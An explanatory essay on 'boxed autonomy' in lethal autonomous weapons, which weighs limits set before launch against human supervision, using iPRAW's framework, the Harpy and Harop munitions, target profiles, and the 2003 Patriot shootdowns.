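# Boxed autonomy in lethal autonomous weapons: can limits set before launch replace human supervision?

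## What boxed autonomy means

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Suppose an army wants to destroy tanks behind a mountain ridge, where its radios do not reach. A commander picks a flying munition with an infrared camera and programs it before launch. It may search only a rectangle ten kilometres by five, and attack only objects whose heat and shape match a tank. If it has found nothing after forty minutes, or if its navigation fails, it disarms its warhead and crashes. Once it is in the air, it has no radio link to the army, so nobody can see the search area, learn what the camera has detected, or call the munition back.

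Boxed autonomy is the use of an autonomous weapon within limits that people set before launch, when no one has immediate situational awareness or an immediate option for intervention. Situational awareness is what a person knows, during the operation, about the target area and the state of the weapon. The option for intervention is a person's practical ability to stop, redirect or take over the weapon after launch. The limits, which form the box, cover the kinds of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks, and what the weapon does when it detects a fault. Governments, officers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone still controls a weapon used like this.

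Boxes vary greatly in size. Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, compared two munitions in slides printed in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation. The BONUS artillery shell has two submunitions that together search about 32,000 square metres, or four and a half football pitches. The CBU-97 bomb has forty, which cover at least 61,000 square metres. Both finish their search soon after firing. The rectangle behind the ridge is more than 1,500 times the size of the BONUS search area, and forty minutes leaves far more time for something in it to change.

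The limit on kinds of target is also less strict than it appears. The munition compares its sensor readings with a target profile, the pattern that makes it treat an object as a target. A commander who restricts the weapon to tanks therefore restricts it to whatever resembles a tank in infrared. Minor and Moyes point out that a profile built on the heat and shape of a military vehicle will fit some other things too, which they call "remainder objects".

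The term comes from diplomacy. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. A Group of Governmental Experts, to which all the treaty's members belong, took over the talks in 2017. In March of that year engineers, lawyers, ethicists, political scientists and military analysts formed the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) to advise the Group. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the panel, which was independent of it. On 9 April 2018, while the Group was meeting, the panel presented its third report, *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018); LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes the session.

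### Two elements of control and a scale

Marcel Dickow, one of the speakers, argued that a weapon system technically switches between two modes, manual and fully automated. He rejected the common view that weapons lie on a continuum from manual to autonomous. The human role does vary by degree, so the panel built its scheme around control.

In an example from iPRAW's 2019 statement to the Group, two weapons both select and attack targets without a human. The first shoots down incoming munitions. The second also fires back at the place they came from. The two are equally autonomous, but firing back requires an understanding of what surrounds the enemy gun and a legal judgement before force is used. Sorting the weapons by autonomy would miss this difference. The Geneva debate also shifted its focus away from autonomy. According to *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* (Dahlmann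 and Dickow, 2019), delegates spent a long time looking for a definition of autonomy before the debate centred on the need for human control.

The panel says human control has two elements: situational awareness (iPRAW calls it "situational understanding") and the option to intervene. People need both by design and in use. Control by design means the technical features that make human control possible, such as the interface and the failure modes. Control in use means the procedures and decisions by which people control the weapon in an operation. For example, an abort button is useful only if the weapon has a receiver and the operators have orders on who may press it. The table gives an example of each combination.

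| | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | A display of the target area and the weapon's state, clear enough for the operator to see why the weapon did what it did | Someone has the job of watching, with enough time and information to do it |
| Option for intervention | A working link, an abort command, a failure mode that halts fire | Orders that settle who may abort an attack and on what grounds |

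According to the 2019 statement, awareness has to cover both the surroundings and the machine because either can change. Civilians may walk in, or a soldier may surrender or be wounded and so gain legal protection. The machine may malfunction, or an enemy may hack it, and a supervisor may catch this before something terrible happens. The operator does not need to understand the software.

Dickow then laid out a scale of human involvement. At the top, a person frequently updates their understanding of the situation and has to act before the weapon can attack. At the bottom, the person has no immediate awareness of the situation and no immediate way to intervene. Anja Dahlmann, who led the iPRAW project at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, called this lowest level boxed autonomy.

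People still have a role. In Dahlmann's description, they have gathered all the information and put all the safeguards in place in advance, and the machine follows predefined failure modes if it detects a problem by itself. For the munition behind the ridge, the information would cover which units are in the rectangle, whether a road or a village lies inside it, and what else there gives off heat like a tank engine. The safeguards are the rectangle, the forty minutes and the profile, and the failure mode is the crash.

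The failure mode is the weakest of these because it responds only to faults that the weapon can detect. If the navigation drifts and a sensor registers the drift, the munition crashes as planned. But if the camera matches a tractor to the tank profile, the software detects no fault and the munition attacks. iPRAW's 2019 statement calls for failure modes that halt the use of force at once and also tell the operator what the situation requires of them. Boxed autonomy allows only the halt, because no operator is in contact with the munition.

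The word "immediate" excludes a live picture of the target area and a command that takes effect before the next attack, but not drone footage from an hour before launch, a self-destruct timer, or a report that arrives when everything is over. Digital Watch's account doesn't define "immediate" in seconds or minutes, which matters for weapons that do have a link to an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), held that supervision requires situational awareness, enough time, and a means to intervene. Human Rights Watch (2025) made a similar point about kill switches, whose usefulness depends on how long the operator has to use them. An operator with a perfect link but only one second to react therefore provides less supervision than the link alone would suggest.

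### How far iPRAW trusted the box

The panel's publications tend to argue against treating the box as enough, though they leave room for exceptions. Its second report, iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), recommended that regulation require commanders to think ahead about what they are committing the weapon to do, set boundaries on the weapon and the mission, and exercise "meaningful oversight during the mission". Boxed autonomy can meet the requirements for forethought and boundaries, but not the one for oversight.

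At the 2018 session, Dickow said that the option to intervene should be available at all times. Boxed autonomy rules this out by definition, yet his scale had a place for it. The report presented that day also contained a looser test, which requires enough control to reflect the operator's intention, so that someone is legally and ethically answerable for what follows. A carefully drawn box might pass that test, because if the commander meant to destroy tanks in that rectangle and the munition destroys one there, it has carried out her intention.

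By 2019 the panel had become more demanding. Drawing on iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019), Dahlmann writes in the Rio volume that autonomous functions require human control before and during the attack. The commander must be able to review the legal assessment and act on the review before the weapon engages. As a general rule, this makes boxed autonomy inadequate. But Dahlmann also writes in the same chapter that no single level of control could suit every weapon and every place. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs develop this point in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (2021), where they argue that the right amount of control depends on the parameters of the attack (what the target is and how long the weapon has), the target's surroundings, and the interaction between human and machine. If a weapon roams a large area for days and its attacks could harm civilians,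 people should stay closely involved. A weapon that shoots down missiles over the open sea needs less supervision than one that stops soldiers from crossing a land border. They even conclude that in many contexts MANTIS, a German air-defence gun system, is under sufficient human control in the mode where no human intervenes.

This last case supports boxed autonomy less than it first appears to, because a mode in which nobody intervenes may still allow someone to. The reasoning still allows a box to replace supervision where the surroundings are simple enough, but it is hard to know that they are. Dahlmann and Dickow accept that machines might follow legal rules in simply structured environments without people in them, but warn that the environment or the enemy's tactics may change and make the assumption false. A supervisor might notice such a change, whereas boxed autonomy requires the assumption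 made at launch to hold until the weapon has finished.

### A second meaning of the term

iPRAW did not keep to one usage. In 2018 "boxed autonomy" named the case without immediate awareness or intervention. In the 2019 statement the panel used the same words for any constraints in time and space on a weapon with autonomous functions, adding that such constraints may soften the effects of autonomy inside the box without making the weapon itself more predictable.

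An air-defence gun that may fire only within a certain arc, for a certain number of hours, with a sergeant at the console who can stop it, is boxed in the 2019 sense but not in the 2018 sense. Negotiators mostly have the wider 2019 sense in mind. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the Group's negotiating draft of that December, lists limits on area and on the number of engagements for autonomous weapons generally, whether or not anyone is watching them. The wider sense leaves out the central dispute, which is about relying on limits alone. Hardly anyone objects to limits as such. From here on, "boxed autonomy" has its 2018 meaning, and "the box" refers only to the limits.

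### Supervision and meaningful human control

Military writers usually sort weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a semi-autonomous weapon as one with a human "in the loop". The weapon stops and waits for a person to act before it continues. A supervised weapon does not wait, but a human "on the loop" watches it and can stop it. An unsupervised weapon is "off the loop", and nobody can guide or stop it after launch. Boxed autonomy is the use of an unsupervised weapon inside a box of limits set before launch.

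Calling a weapon "autonomous" does not specify which of these it is. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adopts the United States definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation. This definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them.

Describing human involvement in terms of loops has a further drawback. Heather Roff, a political scientist, told the Future of Life Institute (2016) that humans will always be the ones who decide to use these systems, and that talk of a human in some loop pushes the difficulties with autonomy aside. The commander behind the ridge is in the larger loop because she planned the mission, but that doesn't settle whether her part in it amounts to control.

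Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to make that point. The standard requires people to control attacks in substance and not only in form. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, trace it to two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without really understanding the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

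Neither of these premises clearly rules out boxed autonomy. Someone decided to launch, so human control is not wholly absent, and that person may have studied the ground for days, unlike the ignorant button-presser. Roff and Moyes leave open how far a human controller may be from the act in distance or time, which is the question boxed autonomy raises. A later list of key elements by Minor and Moyes gives critics more grounds for objecting, because it includes timely human judgement and action and "a potential for timely intervention", as well as reliable technology, accurate information and accountability.

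*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), by Noel Sharkey, sets a standard that no box can meet, however small. It requires a commander to be aware of the target area at the time of each attack and able to react to changes since the planning. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars, published it the day after the iPRAW session. ICRAC nevertheless welcomed iPRAW's split between control by design and control in use, but added that ultimate responsibility for force lies in the specific context of its use. On that view, good engineering and a tight profile cannot make up for a commander who does not know what is in the target area.

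### Where the last human decision falls

Armed forces divide the use of force into steps, which we can use to see how much work boxed autonomy moves to the machine. Dahlmann and Dickow describe the cycle that the US military uses for targets that come up during an operation. Personnel search a designated area for targets that meet initial criteria (find), identify, locate and prioritise a target (fix), and follow it (track). They then choose the desired effect, plan the attack and obtain legal approval (target). After that, they carry out the strike (engage) and review the results (assess).

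In the example behind the ridge, the munition carries out every step from finding to striking, and perhaps nobody reviews the result. Legal approval is given before launch, when no particular tank has been found, so it applies to a whole class of objects. Nobody intervenes between the steps. iPRAW's 2017 report warned that in such a sequence an error at one step can carry through the rest, so a wrong match at "find" can become a wrong strike at "engage".

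Dahlmann describes the same shift as moving the final human decision to a very early stage of the operation, and sees two difficulties in it. The decision becomes more abstract, because the commander chooses a class of targets instead of a specific target. And the longer the interval between decision and engagement, the more likely it is that the surroundings have changed and the original assessment is out of date. A small box with a short duration reduces both problems but does not eliminate them.

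Both difficulties bear on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

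A commander can make some of these judgements before launch. If the rectangle is empty desert and the only vehicles in it are enemy armour, distinction and proportionality may both seem assured. But Dahlmann and Dickow note that other judgements have to wait for the actual situation. They also insist that the law addresses humans, so a human must make the decision even if a machine could one day apply the rules. According to McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, humanitarian law does not explicitly require any particular type or degree of intervention, but personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they normally bear in the operation. A commander who could meet every obligation in advance might not need to be able to intervene at all. Whether any commander could do so depends partly on when an attack begins. Dahlmann observes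 that the law requires judgements on distinction and proportionality during planning, whereas during the attack they become, to some extent, a question of what is feasible. A force that chooses to launch a weapon without a communications link makes many of those later judgements infeasible.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes autonomy as putting distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision and its consequences. Supervision after launch and tight limits set before it both reduce that distance, but institutions have been reluctant to say whether either is enough without the other. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) required sufficient knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings at the moment of activation, but said only that further control during the operation "may be thought necessary". Human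 Rights Watch, responding to a question put to states in May 2025 about whether control exercised beforehand can suffice, said that absolute control is not required and that the value of pre-set parameters depends on their quality and on how far ahead people set them. The dispute over boxed autonomy is about whether control depends on what someone decided before launch or on what someone can still know and do afterwards.

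## The Harpy: a weapon that searches an area alone

Israel's Harpy, which several countries have bought, is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead. It flies to an area its user chose before launch, circles while searching for the signals of air-defence radars, and dives into a radar whose signal matches. It differs from the imagined munition behind the ridge mainly in what it searches for.

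Specialists call such aircraft loitering munitions because they wait over an area instead of flying straight to a known target. Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which strikes on air defences had played an important part, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that users can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is.

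The Harpy's published range and endurance allow for a very large box. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) gives a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours, both taken from IAI. SIPRI gives nine hours for a later version, the Harpy NG, so early models may not stay in the air as long. Nine hours is more than thirteen times the forty minutes in the ridge example.

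Before launch, the user sets the loitering area and the radio frequencies that count as a match. The user may also rank the target radars, so that the weapon moves on to secondary targets if it finds no primary ones. The design limits each Harpy to one attack, in which it destroys itself.

SIPRI found that most loitering weapons destroy themselves if no suitable target appears. According to Watts and Bode, the user of a Harpy NG can choose in advance whether it will instead attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area. Ditching ends the mission without an attack, while choosing a secondary target allows force against a lower-priority target that the user may have studied less.

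The Harpy also breaks off its attack without an operator if the radar stops transmitting, and goes back to circling. A supervisor might abort for that reason too, but might also abort because a bus has pulled up beside the radar. The Harpy can sense only radio signals, so it cannot react to the bus.

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision about a Harpy is to launch it, and that this is not a judgement about a target. IAI told Saxon in 2015 that a person was always in the loop when its weapons acquired targets, but Saxon notes that the company's own promotional text described the Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. IAI's recent sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), also describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

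The political scientist Frank Sauer wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018) that experts unanimously count the Harpy as an existing lethal autonomous weapon, if only for the limited purpose of attacking air defences. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), an American policy report, still lists Harpy-class munitions among fielded weapons that can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger each time. Both sources describe what the weapon can do, but *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

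In 2017 SIPRI identified only four operational loitering weapons that could find, track and attack targets alone after launch, all of them Israeli. American, British and German projects never got beyond development. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI also cites the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. Some of the doubt about boxed autonomy came from the armed forces that would have used it. SIPRI reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

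### The Harop and its operator

IAI unveiled a successor to the Harpy, the Harop, in 2009. Watts and Bode list the same range and endurance for both weapons, but the Harop carries cameras and a two-way link. An operator watches the video, selects a target and authorises the attack. SIPRI reports that the operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, then order the weapon to circle again or destroy itself. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises the operator's role as a way to avoid collateral damage.

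The cameras also let the Harop attack tanks, command posts and supply depots, which the Harpy cannot find unless they transmit a matching signal. According to SIPRI, the Harop kept a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for missions against air defences, while users seemed to prefer to involve an operator when attacking targets such as armoured vehicles.

Azerbaijan reportedly used the operator mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. According to SIPRI, its Harops hit six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian spokesman cited by Watts and Bode said seven people on the bus died. The heat and outline of a bus don't indicate whether its passengers are fighters. An operator with other intelligence has some basis for judging whether they are, though the judgment may be wrong.

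An operator can do this only while the link holds, and drones in Ukraine often lose theirs. Even when the link works, the operator may not use it. IAI sells a smaller weapon, the Mini Harpy, that can work either autonomously or with an operator. When its radio sensor detects a radar, the operator can inspect the spot by camera before approving the attack. In iPRAW's terms, the Mini Harpy has control by design, and the user's orders determine whether there is control in use.

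### Target profiles

A radar might be easier to leave to a machine than a tank or a person because of what the machine matches. *Target Profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes of Article 36, distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A gunner firing an ordinary shell chooses a place and a moment when she believes the target will be there. A commander who launches a Harpy chooses a kind of object, and what the sensor picks up determines where and when the weapon explodes.

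Landmines are a simple example of a weapon whose target profile matches more than its user intends. An army lays anti-personnel mines to injure soldiers, but the profile of a typical one is any weight above ten kilograms, which includes a farmer or a cow. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things press that hard on the ground. The weapon does not distinguish between intended and unintended matches. In Article 36's words, it "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

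Designers can tighten a profile, but then the weapon may miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the pattern. A looser profile catches more targets but also more of everything else. The commander therefore needs to know what else fits the profile, and testers have to find out. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. If its testers try it only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, the commanders won't know that it may also attack civilian traffic. What fits a machine-learned profile can be harder to work out than what fits a list of radio frequencies, because the objects that trigger a false match may look nothing like the target to a human.

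An air-defence radar suits a profile for two further reasons. First, few civilian objects are likely to transmit the same signal. Article 36's example of a finely tuned profile is similar: the sound of an individual warship, which few other objects would match. Second, the sensor detects that the radar is transmitting, which is close to what makes it worth attacking, and the radar stops matching the profile once its crew switch it off.

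A person's legal status has no such signal. Someone who has surrendered may have the same heat signature and outline as a minute earlier. Article 36 doubts that any marker of combatant status would be reliable. It also objects morally that killing people, including soldiers, because they match a pattern reduces them to data points, which better sensors would not change. The paper therefore favours a ban on profiles that represent people. The moral objection is to how the weapon identifies its target, so it does not cover a radar crew who die when a Harpy hits their equipment.

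Even a correct match can lead to a wrong attack. The enemy may have parked the radar beside a hospital, an ally may operate the same model, or friendly troops may have captured one and switched it on. In each case the sensor works and the signal fits the profile, but the profile doesn't include who owns the radar or what is near it. Proportionality depends on what is nearby, which Article 36 points out is harder for a commander to assess when she does not know where the explosion will occur.

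Some participants in the Geneva talks have suggested a second kind of profile, for things that should stop an attack, such as an ambulance. Article 36 sees some use for this in controlled settings, such as a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, but rejects it as a general protection for civilians. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected objects would protect only what the sensor recognises, and many ambulances have no visible markings. Such a list might also make commanders more willing to use the weapon in places they know little about.

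### How information ages after launch

A commander's information about the area starts to go out of date before the weapon arrives. Suppose the last photograph is an hour old at launch, the flight takes an hour and the search lasts six. By the end of the search, the weapon is acting on eight-hour-old information, though it has stayed within every limit.

In a March 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes, the ICRC said that judgements on distinction, proportionality and precautions must be made reasonably close in time to the attack, and that any planning assumptions behind them must remain valid until the strike. In response, Article 36 proposes a duty to limit the area and duration of the search, and a duty to begin it soon enough after the legal judgement for that judgement to still be relevant. A ten-minute search that starts a day after the planning satisfies a limit on duration, but the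 commander may no longer have good grounds for it.

The relevant time is how long the weapon spends searching, which can be much shorter than its time in the air. A user could give a munition with nine hours' endurance only thirty minutes to attack. The Harpy's published figures therefore show only the maximum size of its box.

Searching a bigger area has a similar effect to searching for longer, because the commander is likely to know less about each part of it. But a commander can also know nothing about a very small area, and Article 36 cautions that limits on time and space do not in themselves supply adequate information.

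### An invented example

SIPRI suggested that the Geneva delegates work through scenarios with loitering weapons, varying the complexity of the area, the loitering time and the relationship between operator and weapon. A short calculation can do some of this. Its numbers are invented and don't describe the Harpy or any other real weapon.

A commander sends a munition to search an area for enemy radars. Some objects would match the target profile but would be wrong to attack, such as an ally's radar or one beside a hospital. These wrong objects enter the area at an average rate of r per hour, the weapon attacks each with probability p, and the search lasts T hours. If the weapon could keep attacking, a search would produce rpT wrong attacks on average. If wrong objects arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − exp(−rpT). This ignores the possibility that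 the weapon finds a genuine target first, which would end the search and lower the risk.

The commander believes that r is 0.05, or one wrong object every twenty hours. With p at 0.5 and a two-hour search, the chance of a wrong attack is about 5%. But suppose the front has moved since her last report, an ally now occupies part of the rectangle, and r is really 1. The chance is then about 63%, although the box is the same.

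| Search | Chance of a wrong attack if r = 0.05 | Chance of a wrong attack if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours, unsupervised | 5% | 63% |
| One hour, unsupervised | 2.5% | 39% |
| Two hours, with a supervisor who stops 60% of wrong attacks | 2% | 33% |
| Six minutes, unsupervised | 0.25% | 5% |

Even a small doubt about r raises the risk substantially. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the front has moved, the overall risk of the two-hour search is about 11%, more than double what the commander expects. Well over half of that risk comes from the unlikely case in which her information is wrong.

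How much a shorter search helps depends on when the front moves. If it moved before launch, cutting the search from two hours to one lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. If it moves one hour into the search, a two-hour search has a risk of about 41%, while a one-hour search has already ended and has a risk of only 2.5%. Time limits therefore protect well against changes during the search, but much less well against mistakes made before it.

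In this model, a supervisor who stops 60% of wrong attacks lowers the risk exactly as much as cutting the search from two hours to 48 minutes. But with the supervisor, the weapon still has the full two hours to find a real target, provided that he does not stop correct attacks too. He may also notice that r was misjudged. If he sees allied vehicles on the screen and ends the mission after half an hour, the risk in the bad case falls from 33% to about 10%. No limit set before launch can reproduce this benefit, though its size depends on how well supervisors perform in practice.

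### Predictable weapons and predictable consequences

The example supports both parts of iPRAW's 2019 claim that limits in time and space may soften the effects of autonomy without making the weapon itself more predictable. The panel regards predictability as a technical feature of the weapon. Shortening the search lowers the risk of a wrong attack, but p stays at 0.5, and it is no easier to explain why the weapon attacks half of the wrong objects and ignores the others. The shorter search doesn't improve the estimate of r either. With the one-hour search, the commander expects a risk of 2.5% when the actual risk may be 39%, so her estimate could be off by a factor of sixteen, compared with thirteen for the two-hour search.

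But a commander needs to predict the consequences of using the weapon more than its behaviour, because the law requires her to consider the harm she should expect from an attack. A small enough box can make those consequences predictable even if the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable. With a six-minute search, the risk of a wrong attack is between 0.25% and 5%, whether or not the front has moved, so she can treat a wrong attack as unlikely without knowing which figure is right.

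Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "predictability". The ICRC calls predictability and reliability essential to compliance with humanitarian law. If that means a predictable machine, the box cannot provide it. But Bode and Watts are concerned with unpredictability about where, when and against whom force is used, which they think has grown as loitering munitions fly further and longer. Limits on area and time reduce this kind of unpredictability. Boulanin and colleagues allow for both meanings when they propose controls to "reduce or compensate for" the unpredictability that autonomy introduces. iPRAW's claim is correct about the weapon, but it does not show that a commander cannot foresee the results of a tightly limited attack. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021) likewise assumes that lawful use is feasible in at least isolated situations, and examines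 how its risks compare with those of keeping a human in the loop.

A box small enough to be predictable may be too small to be useful. Suppose that genuine enemy radars switch on once an hour on average and the weapon always attacks them. Ignoring wrong attacks, a two-hour search then has an 86% chance of hitting one, and a six-minute search about 10%. Short searches are a particular problem for the Harpy, which is attractive because it can wait hours for a radar whose location nobody knows.

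The commander also needs an upper limit on r that she has good reason to trust, though not an exact figure. A six-minute search keeps the risk to 5% only if r is no higher than 1, and at ten wrong objects an hour the risk is 39%. An enemy can make that limit harder to set, because the formula treats wrong objects as arriving by chance, whereas a radar crew who expect an attack may choose to set up among civilian buildings. SIPRI judged in 2017 that unsupervised autonomy would be safe and reliable only in situations that programmers could predict and in which no adversary was trying to defeat the system, conditions that an attack on air defences hardly meets.

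This is why people who accept some autonomous weapons can still disagree about the Harpy. Article 36's proposed rules could permit a weapon that attacks only radars, if its user understood its target profile and kept the area and duration small enough to make sound legal judgements. Sauer proposed a stricter policy for Germany, which would allow full autonomy only in fixed defences that fire at incoming objects, under time pressure and in uncluttered surroundings. A ship's gun crew can often see their surroundings and put an upper limit on r. A commander who sends a Harpy over enemy territory has to base that limit on intelligence reports, and if they are wrong, she may not find out until after the attack.

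## Air and missile defence: how much supervision adds

Unlike a commander who has launched a Harpy, the crew of a ship's gun can stop their weapon. Air and missile defences combine preset limits with a person on watch, so they are useful for studying what supervision adds.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, is their last defence against incoming missiles. Its radar detects a fast object heading for the ship, its computer uses the object's speed and course to assess whether it is a threat, and the gun corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. In manual mode, the gun fires only when a crew member presses the fire button. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stop it. They have little time to do so, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, and one flying at 700 metres per second in under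 three.

Patriot, an American missile system that defends troops and bases on land, has a similar pair of modes. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise a launch, while in automatic mode Patriot launches unless an operator halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft of every kind, and Hawley thinks the Army never fully understood the difference.

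At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, observe that the debate on autonomous weapons usually treats these systems as unproblematic because people assume they work under strict limits. There are good reasons for this view. Few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. The weapon stays with the ship or base it protects, so its crew can learn what normally flies nearby. A person also supervises the weapon, which is a condition of the exemption for such defences in the US directive on autonomous weapons. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, also counts air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, but warns that friendly aircraft remain at risk.

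### Interception and counterattack

Much of this acceptance depends on what the weapon hits, which is why iPRAW distinguished intercepting munitions from firing back at their source. To intercept a mortar shell, a computer needs the shell's path, which also provides most of the justification for firing because it ends inside the base.

Tracing a mortar round's path backwards shows where it was fired from, but not what else is there. The crew may have fired from a school yard and driven away. Someone has to find out who is there now before judging whether a strike would be proportionate.

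Return fire also allows more time for a decision than interception does. The shell lands within seconds, so an interceptor that waits for a person may be useless, but return fire can wait for a drone to inspect the site. The mortar crew may escape in the meantime, but the base has already dealt with the shell. A force could therefore let the system intercept automatically and still require a human decision before it strikes back. Interception has risks too, since falling debris may hit people and the object on the radar may be an aircraft with people in it.

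### The 2003 shootdowns

Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft twice during the invasion of Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby were watching for ballistic missiles. Their computer matched the Tornado's flight to the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and their screen showed it coming straight at them.

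The battery then sent an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The missile killed the pilot and navigator.

According to Hawley, commanders responded by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April a Patriot battalion in central Iraq detected what its system classified as a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director, who was in charge of its fire, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18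 returning from Baghdad and killed the pilot.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. CNA reports that the system misclassified the F/A-18. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes that the interceptor's seeker, with no ballistic missile to find, picked up the aircraft instead. On either account, the extra check failed because the man responsible for it did not know, or did not remember, what his order would do.

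### What the inquiries found about the operators

The British inquiry found that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had complied with their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

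The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought that more information about the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also faulted the programmed target profile for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when one based on the known Iraqi threat would have been much narrower.

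A US Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The crews in both cases had done what their training and commanders encouraged. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army had cut crews' training and put less experienced people in the control stations. CNA is more critical of the operator. An early-warning aircraft had tracked the F/A-18 and reported it as friendly, but the operator had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the track before giving the order.

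The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It called for more operator involvement and control.

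A system can be right nearly always and still be dangerous, because when real targets are scarce, even rare errors make up a large share of its shots. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one for every 20,500, but they were two of only eleven engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives three in twelve because it includes an American F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to. The F-16's pilot fired first and destroyed the battery's radar or other equipment, with no casualties.

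They also show that a veto lowers the share of wrong shots only if it blocks wrong launches more often than correct ones. A supervisor who blocked half of all launches at random would, on average, prevent one of the two shootdowns, but he would also let four or five of the nine missiles through, and the share of wrong shots would stay at 18%. A supervisor who blocked 90% of wrong launches and only 10% of correct ones would reduce that share to about 2%. He could do this only if he had information that the computer lacked or had misread.

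### From controller to monitor

Bode and Watts examined Patriot and three other cases in detail, and catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They conclude that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators went from controlling the weapon to monitoring it, a role that is minimal but "impossibly complex". An operator has little to do for hours, then has seconds to find an error in a process she no longer carries out herself.

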